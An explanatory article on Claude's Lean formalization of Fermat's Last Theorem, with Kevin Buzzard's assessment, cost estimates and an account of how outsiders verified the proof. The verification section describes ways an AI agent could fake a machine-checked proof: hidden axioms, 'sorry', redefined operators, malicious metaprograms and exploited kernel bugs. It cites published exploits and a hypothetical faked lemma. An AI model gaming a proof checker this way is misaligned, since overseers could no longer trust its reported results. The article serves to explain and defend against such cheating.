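# How mathematicians and the press reacted to Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

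## What Claude did, and what it means to formalize a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The British mathematician Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Over 11 days in August 2026, Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a version of his proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Anthropic published the result on 4 September. Mathematicians call such a rewriting a formalization, or an autoformalization when an AI system does the work. Mathematicians and the general press both commented on the publication, and some press headlines credited Claude with solving a problem that Wiles had solved three decades earlier.

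### The theorem and Wiles's proof

Pierre de Fermat wrote the statement in the margin of a book around 1637 and added that he had a marvelous proof, too long for the margin. No such proof was ever found. Wiles announced his own in June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Sir Andrew Wiles* recounts that a referee found a large error later that year, and that Wiles spent about a year repairing the proof with a former student, Richard Taylor. Gerd Faltings (1995) pointed out in *The Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that they bypassed the gap and never closed it. The corrected proof appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1995.

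Wiles proved the theorem indirectly, by showing that a solution to Fermat's equation would lead to a contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5 (earlier mathematicians had dealt with the smaller exponents). Gerhard Frey used such a solution to write down an elliptic curve, a cubic equation in two variables, which in this case is y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Jean-Pierre Serre and Kenneth Ribet showed that this curve could not be modular, meaning it could not correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric type of function. *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* (Darmon, 2007) explains that Wiles then had to show that every elliptic curve in a broad class, the semistable ones, is modular. The Frey curve is semistable, so it would have to be both modular and not modular, which means the solution cannot exist.

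### What Lean requires

Claude used Lean, a language and proof assistant. The author states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The author has to mark any unfinished part of a proof with the word "sorry", so gaps stay visible. Most projects start from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean, which a community of mathematicians maintains.

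A textbook on Fermat's Last Theorem may open with the remark that it is enough to treat n = 4 and odd primes, which readers accept without a written proof. In Lean, somebody has to prove that every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. If d is that factor and n = dm, they then have to show that aⁿ equals (aᵐ)ᵈ, do the same for b and c, and confirm that aᵐ, bᵐ and cᵐ are still positive. Together, these steps show that a solution for the exponent n yields one for the exponent d. Ambiguous notation can also stop the checker. On the ninth day of Claude's run, a file failed because "Gamma" is the name of both a function on the complex numbers and a family of matrix groups. Claude had to specify which one it meant, though a number theorist would know from context.

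None of this is hard, and Mathlib already has the facts about exponents. Formalizing Wiles's argument is harder because a published proof relies on centuries of earlier results, and only a tiny fraction of them exist in Lean. Whoever formalizes the argument must also formalize most of what it cites.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement is the one people intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a statement written by an AI system can be vacuous or lack a hypothesis and still have a valid proof. It cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their originals. The risk is slight for the Fermat project's main claim, because the theorem fits on one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

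### Finding a proof, checking it, understanding it

People often use "solved" or "proved" for three different achievements: finding a proof, checking it, and understanding why it works. In June 1993 Wiles had found most of a proof, but nobody else had checked it. A referee then discovered a gap. That discovery didn't show how to get around the gap, which took a deep understanding of the argument. By the end of 1995 number theorists had a complete proof that referees had approved, along with expositions from which others could learn the ideas.

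Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem checked a proof that already existed and that specialists already believed. A machine has now confirmed every step, but that doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the mathematics better. A more extreme case followed in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, discovered while working with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean but no written paper, for a proof of more than 250,000 pages. The discovery and the machine check came together, and people still have to understand the proof. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, wrote at the time that formalization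 does not make human scrutiny redundant.

### Failed attempts and a new platform

The Fermat project began because Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on a job that specialists expected to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human effort to formalize the proof since 2024.

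Several early attempts failed. They used agents, which are copies of the model that each carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic reports that the agents had some success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind much of the tooling, adds that they duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, come from these attempts.

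The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group and collaborators had built for formalizing mathematics with many agents at once. Anthropic credits it with three improvements. It kept a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies, so agents could see what to attempt next. It stored statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up compilation, the process by which Lean turns source files into checked results. It also attached a plain-language description to every statement, so agents could find and reuse existing results.

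Separating statements from proofs helps many agents work at once. If they all edit one set of files, a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that relies on it, and the agents get in each other's way. On Prove2Me, an agent can submit what Chen and colleagues call a proof-sketch, which is a complete proof of a theorem that imports other statements, some of which nobody has proved yet. The sketch establishes that the theorem holds if those statements do. Each unproved statement becomes a self-contained problem that another agent can take up without loading the theorem above it, and once all of them have proofs, the platform marks the parent theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after submission, so finished proofs don't have to be redone because a statement changed.

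Agents can also submit disproofs. In an earlier project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about high-dimensional cubes, one agent wrote a proof sketch that relied on a lemma a second agent showed to be false. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

It is hard to say how much of the later success to credit to the platform. DAPLab treats the Fermat result as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes further and calls the platform the only variable that changed. Anthropic's account doesn't support that claim, because the successful run also used a new harness, the software that starts and coordinates the agents, and Anthropic gives no comparison with the model held fixed. Chen and colleagues write that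 the effects of stronger models and better tools are impossible to separate in their own earlier projects.

### The eleven days

The successful run started in the early hours of 7 August 2026. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument that Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor had published in 1995. That version depends on several deep theorems, and the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* mostly records when the agents proved each one.

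Much of the argument concerns the Frey curve's mod p representation, which describes how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers rearrange certain points on the curve. Barry Mazur's work shows that this representation does not break into simpler pieces. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, but they finished it that evening. By the sixth day they had proved more than 10,000 theorems. They proved the central step of Ribet's argument on the eighth day. On the eleventh morning they proved the case they needed of a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, which supplies the modular form from which Wiles's argument starts. Two of the deepest parts remained unproved until the end: modularity lifting, which Wiles uses to get from that starting point to the modularity of the Frey curve, and the remainder of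 Ribet's theorem, which derives a contradiction from that modularity. At 10 p.m. on 17 August an agent proved the last open statement, and the rest of the tree was complete within seconds.

The agents proved these theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. Buzzard notes in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the part based on Mazur's work covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An older Lean formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller ones.

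Agents wrote the intermediate statements as well as the proofs, and usually had other agents check a statement before anyone worked on it. These checks sometimes failed. On the last morning, a reviewing agent passed a lemma that was false as written, and another agent caught the error by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Such mistakes waste time but do not affect the correctness of the final proof, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, and a true but unsuitable statement will not help prove the theorem it was written for.

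A "proved" mark on Prove2Me did not complete the check, because the platform compiles each proof separately. About 25 minutes after the last statement closed, an agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every proof outside the platform the next morning and, a day later, built the whole tree as a single Lean project. That build succeeds only if the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, with no "sorry" anywhere. A separate tool, the comparator, confirmed that the statement was the intended one.

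The finished proof runs to about 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib. Claude proved 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. The line count is a poor guide to mathematical content. About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate, and when Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the work, Claude described the comparison with Mathlib as a raw count of two things built differently.

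During the run, a general-purpose internal research model produced about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes. Anthropic describes the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which it sells. The Next Web calculated that this many output tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price. Anthropic did not pay that amount, and the figure excludes the failed attempts and staff time, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

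### What the people contributed

Humans wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They commented now and then on priorities or offered encouragement. Peng's instructions were of the order of "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which tells the agents where to work and leaves the method to them. (The Jacobian is a geometric object built from a curve, and the proof needs it in a particular modern form.)

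Anthropic's description of Claude as working "largely autonomously" is fair on that evidence, as long as one remembers that the agents had a published proof to follow and Mathlib to build on. The opening reduction also follows the Imperial College project's plan, and 106 files adapt code, with credit, from that project and from the older formalization for smaller exponents.

The work required more than transcription, because the literature does not show which version of an argument will be easiest to formalize in Lean. The agents had to make such choices constantly. On the fifth day, one of them got stuck classifying certain objects on a modular curve geometrically and found an algebraic route instead. A day later, prompted by a human reviewer's remark, Claude reread the finished Mazur section and concluded that it had followed an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper rather than the 1978 one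 that people usually cite. Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematical commentary in these excerpts, but they suggest a fair amount of local problem-solving within a proof whose overall plan was 31 years old.

### How Anthropic described the result

Anthropic's announcement called the work the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic wrote that the new part was the verification, which it compared to checking a computation with a calculator. It contrasted this with its own work on the Riemann hypothesis, which had produced new mathematics the previous month.

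Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis produced a new result, whereas number theorists already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true before Claude formalized its proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeros of a certain function that govern the distribution of the primes all lie on one vertical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians could prove this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic reported that Claude, told to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis, failed to prove it but raised the proven share to 67.2%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

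Anthropic saw the value of the Fermat work in its implications for other proofs. If a model can formalize an argument this long in under two weeks, authors could attach a machine-checked version to a new paper and save referees some of the months that checking now takes. Anthropic expects this to matter most for proofs that AI systems write, because people may have no other feasible way to keep up with them. It added that a formalized proof should not replace an explanation that humans can understand.

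## Kevin Buzzard's assessment: nothing new in mathematics, much new in formalization

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, published his opinion of Claude's proof on the day Anthropic announced it. He thought mathematicians could learn almost nothing from it about the theorem, but a great deal about what machines can now formalize. Buzzard is a number theorist at Imperial College London who wrote his doctorate under Richard Taylor. As a graduate student, he attended the first of Wiles's three Cambridge lectures in 1993 and found it incomprehensible. In a July blog post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he recalled that about nine years ago he realized he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. He then turned to Lean, and is now a maintainer of Mathlib.

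### What the Imperial project promised

Buzzard had talked since 2017 about formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He wrote a grant proposal in 2023, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, approved it in 2024. He says the grant is £1 million over five years.

Buzzard's proposal was to "reduce" the theorem to the 1980s rather than prove it completely. He would write down a precise list of results that mathematicians knew by then and prove in Lean that they imply Fermat's Last Theorem. He planned to assume results such as Mazur's theorem, from the 1970s. He compared this to formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor, about 150 pages, without formalizing their references. He chose this narrower goal because the full proof runs to 2,000 or 3,000 pages, as he explained in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026), a talk he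 gave in Exeter on 8 April, while formalization projects before 2023 had covered a few hundred pages at most.

He also chose a different proof from the one Claude later formalized. The Imperial project follows a more modern one, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger and other work from this century. He further promised the EPSRC that he would add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create a "dynamic document" in which people could explore the modern proof.

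His work in 2025 shows how much these other aims mattered to him. He and several collaborators spent most of the year defining a space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, and proving that the space is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so the project's terms allowed him to assume it, but he wanted the objects in Mathlib. Automorphic forms are central to the Langlands program, a large and still unfinished body of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. Buzzard named teaching Lean about that program as one of his main reasons for taking on Fermat. He also listed checking that the old proof was right, but told the audience not to take that reason too seriously.

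### What he expected of AI in the spring

In the spring of 2026, Buzzard did not expect a machine to finish formalizing the proof soon. *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, a Science News article about the growing use of AI in formalization, reported that he had seen no AI advance that would help him in his own work. He allowed that within five years some tool might be able to formalize the Fermat proof quickly, and wondered whether autoformalization would one day "be able to eat the literature".

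Buzzard explained this caution in his Exeter talk. AI systems had already had some striking successes. In March the company Math Inc. had formalized a prize-winning proof on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, apparently in a week, and a group at Meta had used 13,000 Claude agents to formalize a 700-page combinatorics textbook in the same time. Buzzard joked that he could spend the EPSRC's money on a round-the-world cruise, come back in 2028 and formalize all of Fermat in a week with the tools available then. He laughed at Math Inc.'s plan to formalize the whole proof, but said he might stop laughing later.

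He doubted such plans because of the definitions they required. In every recent success, he argued, the definitions were already in Mathlib or easy to write down, often in a line or two of Lean. The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs objects such as Shimura varieties, which Mathlib lacked and which take careful planning to define in a usable way. He had tried a smaller case by asking an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, and by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition by hand.

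Buzzard ended by challenging anyone who thought AI would finish formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to autoformalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof takes up a 150-page paper, and to define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties, which classify certain higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. He was confident that by 2029 he could reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s, but he could not see a path to formalizing everything by then. He added that AI optimists would say it would all be done within a year.

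The optimists were right, as Claude's agents proved the last open statement on 17 August, a little over four months after the talk. On the way they proved as much of Mazur's work as the Fermat argument needs, which meets most of the first challenge. Buzzard did not discuss the second challenge again in his September post.

By then he had changed his mind about what was possible. In May an AI system had produced a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, using a deep theorem from global class field theory, an area of number theory dating from the early 20th century. Formalizing that area had "seemed like a fantasy" to Buzzard as late as 2025. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's Sol model in formalizing the whole counterexample, including the class field theory. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Buzzard ran the code, found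 that it proved hard theorems, and concluded that large AI-written developments of mathematics were inevitable. The Fermat result was therefore consistent with what he was writing in July, although it contradicted what he had said in April.

He is still somewhat concerned about definitions. On 13 August, when Claude was a week into its run, he published Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, which presents Lean statements, without proofs, of 50 important theorems from recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*. His team had managed to state the results of about a fifth of the papers published there since 2020, and he thought getting anywhere near all of them would be a formidable challenge, because so many involve objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define.

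Fermat's Last Theorem is a one-line statement about whole numbers, so it is unusually easy to check that Lean has certified the intended theorem. With a theorem about automorphic forms, a wrong definition could lead Lean to certify a statement nobody intended. Claude's run shows that AI systems can now write difficult definitions well enough to prove hard theorems with them, which is more than Buzzard expected in April. The run is weaker evidence that the definitions match the ones number theorists use.

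### The two halves of the verdict

Buzzard compiled Claude's code and ran the standard checking tool on it before posting about the work on his blog, Xena, on 4 September. He wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". As far as he could see, it faithfully followed the early literature on the proof and added nothing to it.

On autoformalization, Buzzard argued that if a swarm of AI agents can formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, people will start to formalize modern research as they produce it, and refereeing will become far less painful. He also noted that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last theorem left to formalize on a list of 100 that the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had set as targets some 20 years earlier.

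The Next Web complained that most coverage had taken only the first half. The two halves are consistent because they concern different questions. Buzzard was almost certain that the theorem was true, so a successful check could hardly change his mind about it. He had been much less sure that a machine could carry out the check, and had said in April that he could see no path to it by 2029, so the 13 million lines of Lean could overturn his recent view of AI.

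Buzzard also distinguishes confidence in a proof from understanding of it. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?*, posted on Xena on 1 October 2026, he wrote that the deepest AI proofs tend to come with a poor write-up or none, and sometimes with a Lean formalization that gives "super-human confidence" in their correctness but little clue to where the ideas came from. The lack of explanation did not matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, because number theorists already had the explanations from the 1990s.

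Buzzard expects formalization to be more informative where the literature is less secure. Proofs in the Langlands program often run to more than a hundred pages and cite a dozen older papers of similar length, and he has compared the result to a game of telephone, according to 凤凰网's *拥抱AI后，他是世界上最快乐的数学家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Elizabeth Weil's New York Magazine profile of him. Some papers assume results that are merely "known to the experts". He hopes machines will flag every incomplete argument, and that he will learn whether his paranoia about the field is justified.

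The Fermat run only partly supports that forecast. Wiles's argument is among the most closely studied proofs in modern mathematics, and the agents worked from an exposition that specialists had written to make it accessible. A recent paper in the Langlands program may have had only a handful of careful readers. If such a paper contains real gaps, a machine would have to distinguish them from its own failures to follow the text, and then somebody would have to fill them. Buzzard saw a small example of how this could go in July, when an AI tool built by the company Logos Research rejected a claim in a document he had given it and supplied an explicit counterexample. The claim was false, but the error was not in the published literature. Another AI system had written the document and had described a standard construction incorrectly.

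### From 99.9% to 100%

Buzzard wrote in a September post that he was on record as 99.9% sure that the old proof was fine, while most number theorists were 100% sure. He attributed the difference to his work in formalization, which has made him more suspicious of the literature than most of his colleagues. 凤凰网 also reported that he was 99.9% sure before Claude's proof.

A machine-checked proof is a good reason to give up the last tenth of a percent of doubt. If Buzzard is now 100% certain, that is consistent with his remark that mathematicians learn essentially nothing from the work, because the change is as small as he had implied it would be. Any remaining doubt concerns Lean and the computer that ran it, and has little to do with number theory.

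The formalization supports the theorem more than it supports the 1995 papers. Claude's agents proved special cases where the literature proves general results, and in places they used their own arguments. The formalization would therefore not have revealed an error in a part of the papers that the agents didn't need or worked around, though nobody has suggested that there is one.

### What he told Anthropic and what he wrote himself

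Anthropic emailed Buzzard before the result was public, while he was at a music festival in Wales with almost no phone reception. He glanced at the subject line, assumed the sender was a crank and didn't read the message until about a week later. According to 凤凰网, his son, who works at Anthropic, called and told him to check his inbox. Some people at the company had worried that he would be angry, but he congratulated them and told them to go ahead and publish.

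The company also helped him examine the proof. It gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, since the code is too large for an ordinary computer to handle comfortably. It also gave him web pages that he found easier to browse than the Lean files.

Anthropic's announcement included two statements from Buzzard. In the first, he called the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He added that the proof's many layers, each relying on the ones below, show that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. In the second, he looked ahead to tools that would remove errors from the literature, reduce referees' workload and check mathematics written by language models.

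Buzzard makes the same case for autoformalization in his blog post. Only the post includes his sentence about "essentially nothing", his remarks about money, and his guess that Anthropic would consider its job done and leave the explaining to others. Someone who read only the announcement would have missed how little he thought the work added to number theory, but would not have been misled about what kind of work it was, because Anthropic wrote that the novelty lay in the verification.

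Buzzard could compile the code and see what it proved, but he had not watched the run, and in the announcement he attributed the figure of 11 days to Anthropic's researchers. His blog post gives the figure without attribution.

The family connection and the borrowed machine are reasons to read Buzzard's enthusiasm with a little caution. They matter less for his judgment that the proof is correct, because Anthropic published the code and others can repeat the check. He was also excited about formalization long before Anthropic took an interest in it, and he published the least flattering assessment of the result himself, within hours of the announcement.

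### What the run may have cost

Buzzard wrote in his post that he had received £1 million for five years' work, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in its 11 days. Anthropic has not published a cost. The Next Web estimated $300,000 by multiplying the run's six billion output tokens by $50 per million, the list price of Claude Fable 5.1.

The Next Web called the $300,000 figure an illustration rather than a cost, because running a model costs Anthropic less than it charges customers. The figure is therefore too high for the output tokens alone. It is too low for the whole project because it leaves out failed attempts, staff time, the computers that compiled the Lean code, and the development of the model and the platform. It also leaves out the text the model read, which customers pay for too, and dozens of agents consulting one another's work for 11 days must have read a great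 deal.

In a talk in April, Buzzard put the cost of Meta's combinatorics textbook at $100,000 for 700 pages, or a little over $140 a page (he rounded this to $200). If the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, $300,000 works out at $100 to $150 a page. The comparison is rough, because the two totals may not count the same things and the Fermat pages are much harder, but the figure is in line with what an earlier project reported.

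It is still unclear whether Anthropic spent more than the grant. At about $1.30 to the pound, £1 million is $1.3 million, so the costs missing from the calculation would have to total roughly another $1 million for Anthropic to have spent more. That is possible if they include salaries and failed runs. The comparison is also uneven because the money bought different things. Anthropic got a complete proof of the theorem, which Buzzard never promised. The EPSRC is paying for a partial proof, a better Mathlib and a document that people can learn from.

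### What remains of the Imperial project

Buzzard wrote that it would be naive to conclude he had no work left. Claude's proof achieves some of the project's aims and goes well past one of them, since it proves everything from the axioms, while he had planned to assume results from the 1980s. But no one has yet formalized the modern proof. In April he had worked out on paper how to deduce Fermat's Last Theorem from those results, apart from a modularity lifting theorem that he intended to cover in lectures that summer. He or his doctoral student Andrew Yang would then start on the formal version, on which Yang had already made some progress.

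The contributions to Mathlib also continue. Claude's code cannot currently replace them, partly because Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI systems and its human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-written code.

Claude's proof may have the least effect on the document for human readers. Formalization projects often use a blueprint, a chart that shows each statement and the results it depends on. Buzzard wants one that starts from Fermat's Last Theorem and works downwards, so that readers can expand any step to see how it follows from simpler ones, and collapse it when the detail is too much. Anthropic published a written walk-through of its proof alongside the code, which partly serves this purpose, but it covers the argument from the 1990s. Buzzard thought it unlikely that the company would produce anything similar for the modern argument.

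He has since found funding to pursue the same aims on a larger scale. On 27 October, Imperial College London announced in *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) that the trading firm XTX Markets would fund a Langlands Lab under his direction. The grant is five times the sum he gives for his Fermat grant. The lab plans to use AI to look for new results in the Langlands program and to verify them in Lean. It also plans to write papers that make the results accessible to other mathematicians and to build free interactive tools for working through the proofs.

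## How outsiders checked the proof

Nobody has read all 13 million lines of Claude's proof. On the day of the announcement, a commenter in a Hacker News thread (jlebar, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had merely swapped one verification problem for another. Others replied that the new problem is much smaller, because people only have to read the theorem's one-line statement and trust the program that checked the proof. Kevin Buzzard published the results of his checks the same day, and other outsiders added theirs within a week.

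These checks test whether Claude really formalized the proof. They add little evidence for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, which number theorists already believed. If an agent had cheated, the code would be worthless as a formalization, even though the theorem would still be true.

### Compiling the code

The first check is to download the code and see whether Lean compiles it. Rute (2025) pointed out in the Lean community's chat that many AI-written proofs fail at this point. Claude's proof compiled, though Buzzard wrote on Xena that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. Anthropic reports that a clean build on such a machine takes 5 hours and 52 minutes. Anyone can repeat the check in principle, but few people own the hardware.

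A successful build means that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of every theorem in the project. It also rules out circular reasoning. The agents on Prove2Me proved each theorem by assuming the ones below it, so two theorems could in principle have relied on each other. This cannot happen in a complete build, because a Lean file can import only files that Lean has already compiled.

A Lean proof can compile even if it depends on unproved assumptions. Lean gives only a warning when a file contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, and authors can declare any statement as an axiom. An agent stuck on Mazur's theorem could have declared it an axiom in one line, and an ordinary build would still have succeeded.

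### Listing the axioms

Lean has a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through a lemma thousands of steps below. A "sorry" anywhere in the proof appears in the list as an axiom of its own. For Claude's theorem, the list has three entries, the same three that Mathlib relies on:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
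- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once a proof has grouped them into classes.

Mathematicians use all three principles without comment. Rute estimates that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, so a short list matters.

On 9 September, the security firm Trail of Bits showed what can happen when people skip this list. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short Lean "proof" of the theorem. The proof is nonsense, but Lean 4.33.1 accepted it, as shown by the blue ticks that mark accepted proofs.

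The trick depends on Lean having two ways to evaluate an expression. It can apply the definitions step by step, or it can compile them into machine code and run that, which is much faster. Both should give the same answer. While trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6, Trail of Bits found a case where they did not, in a function that extracts part of a string. If a program requests one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gives the empty string, since there is no text there, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

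One evaluation therefore proves that the piece is empty, and the other proves that it contains the words "a truly marvelous proof", so together they prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel was not at fault. A proof can use an answer from compiled code only through `native_decide`, and Lean then adds an axiom stating that the compiled code is correct. When Trail of Bits ran `#print axioms` on the false proof, the command listed the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The repair is in version 4.34.0-rc1.

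Anthropic had moved Claude's code to Lean 4.33, so the version that checked the proof contained the bug, but the proof could not have exploited it. If any of its roughly 29,500 theorems had used `native_decide`, the list of axioms for the final theorem would include an extra one, and it doesn't. A tick in the editor means only that Lean accepted a proof from some set of axioms, and the reader has to request the list to see which ones.

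### The final statement and the comparator

A proof can compile, use only the standard axioms and still prove the wrong theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the statement at the top of Claude's project. In it, n, a, b and c are natural numbers with `3 ≤ n`, `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`, and the conclusion is `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`. Without the conditions that a, b and c are positive, the statement would be false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ.

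Even a statement this plain could mislead, because a project could give "+" or "^" a new meaning earlier in the file. Rute mentions a simpler trick, declaring variables with contradictory properties just above the theorem so that anything can be proved from them.

The comparator guards against both. It starts from a reference file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib, then confirms that the project proves exactly that statement. The reference file doesn't contain the project's definitions, so they can't change what the statement means. As a further safeguard, Anthropic's build derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's.

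Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, mentions only this comparison of statements, and at least one Hacker News reader concluded that the comparator had not checked the proof. Others pointed out that it also checks the axioms and replays the entire proof through the kernel.

The replay is useful because a Lean project can contain metaprograms, programs that run during compilation and help build proofs. A malicious one might interfere with the kernel while both are running. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) describe a flaw of this kind, which Patrick Hulin found in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw did not affect the comparator.

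Anthropic ran the comparator on the released files, but one reader noticed that its repository still listed the formalization's status as "self-assessed". That makes Buzzard's run useful too, and he got the same result. Anthropic also checked the proof with nanoda, a separate version of Lean's kernel that other people wrote in the programming language Rust. Anthropic made small changes to nanoda for speed, without altering its logical rules, and it accepted every declaration. If Claude's proof had exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, it would also have had to pass nanoda's checks.

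### Kernel bugs and the search for trickery

Only six weeks earlier, both Lean and nanoda had accepted a false proof, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reported. Ramana Kumar had published the proof, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, on 25 July. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

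Kumar used AI to produce the disproof, which exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the exploit worked even against the comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a plain falsehood on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

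Claude's agents wrote their proofs for Lean 4.30, which lacked the two July fixes. When the team moved the code to version 4.33, it had to repair 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually. The move also provided some evidence that the proof didn't rely on either bug, because a proof that did should have stopped working in the newer version.

The move could not expose bugs that nobody had found yet. Hacker News readers pointed out that OpenAI's models had found several more problems in Lean during August, which the developers then patched. One reader argued that a proof by an AI system deserves less trust than one by a mathematician, who would be unlikely to cheat by exploiting a bug or even to know how. Another said they had never seen a kernel bug lead to a false proof in good faith, only through obscure metaprogramming.

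Buzzard looked for that sort of code. The Next Web reports that he asked an agent to flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it flagged. They defined a convenience tactic, a small program that saves effort in writing proofs. He also said that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problem in the version used. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code was plainly developing the mathematics the proof needs. His blog post of 4 September describes the build and the comparator but not this search, so the details rest on The Next Web's account.

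The search depended on an agent to sort 13 million lines correctly, and Buzzard saw only what it flagged. The content of the code is probably better evidence, because an agent that could make Lean accept any statement could have "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem on the first day, without building up the theory of modular curves.

This argument is weaker against a small cheat. One Hacker News reader imagined an agent that couldn't get past the paywall on a paper and faked the one lemma it needed. The surrounding mathematics would be genuine, so the fake would be hard to spot by looking at the project as a whole. Nobody has reported such a fake, and it would still have had to survive the change of Lean version, the comparator and nanoda.

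It is also unclear how long human review will remain a good defense. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a LessWrong post about a wager on this question, notes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, Claude included, could see that it was a cheat. One side is betting that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

### Exponents below 17

Buzzard also explained how the proof deals with small exponents. The final statement covers every exponent from 3 upwards, but the part of Claude's code that follows Wiles works only for prime exponents of 17 and above.

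Every other exponent reduces to an odd prime or 4. A solution for exponent 15, for example, would give one for exponent 3, since a¹⁵ is the cube of a⁵. Fermat proved the case of exponent 4.

The limit of 17 comes from Mazur's part of the argument, which shows that a Frey curve has no point of order p. Claude's version uses a point on the Jacobian of a modular curve and works only if that point is not zero. The point's order, which is the number of copies of it that must be added together to reach zero, is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For p = 17 the fraction is 16/12, or 4/3, so the order is 4 and the argument works. It fails for p = 13 because the fraction is 12/12, or 1, and a point of order 1 is zero.

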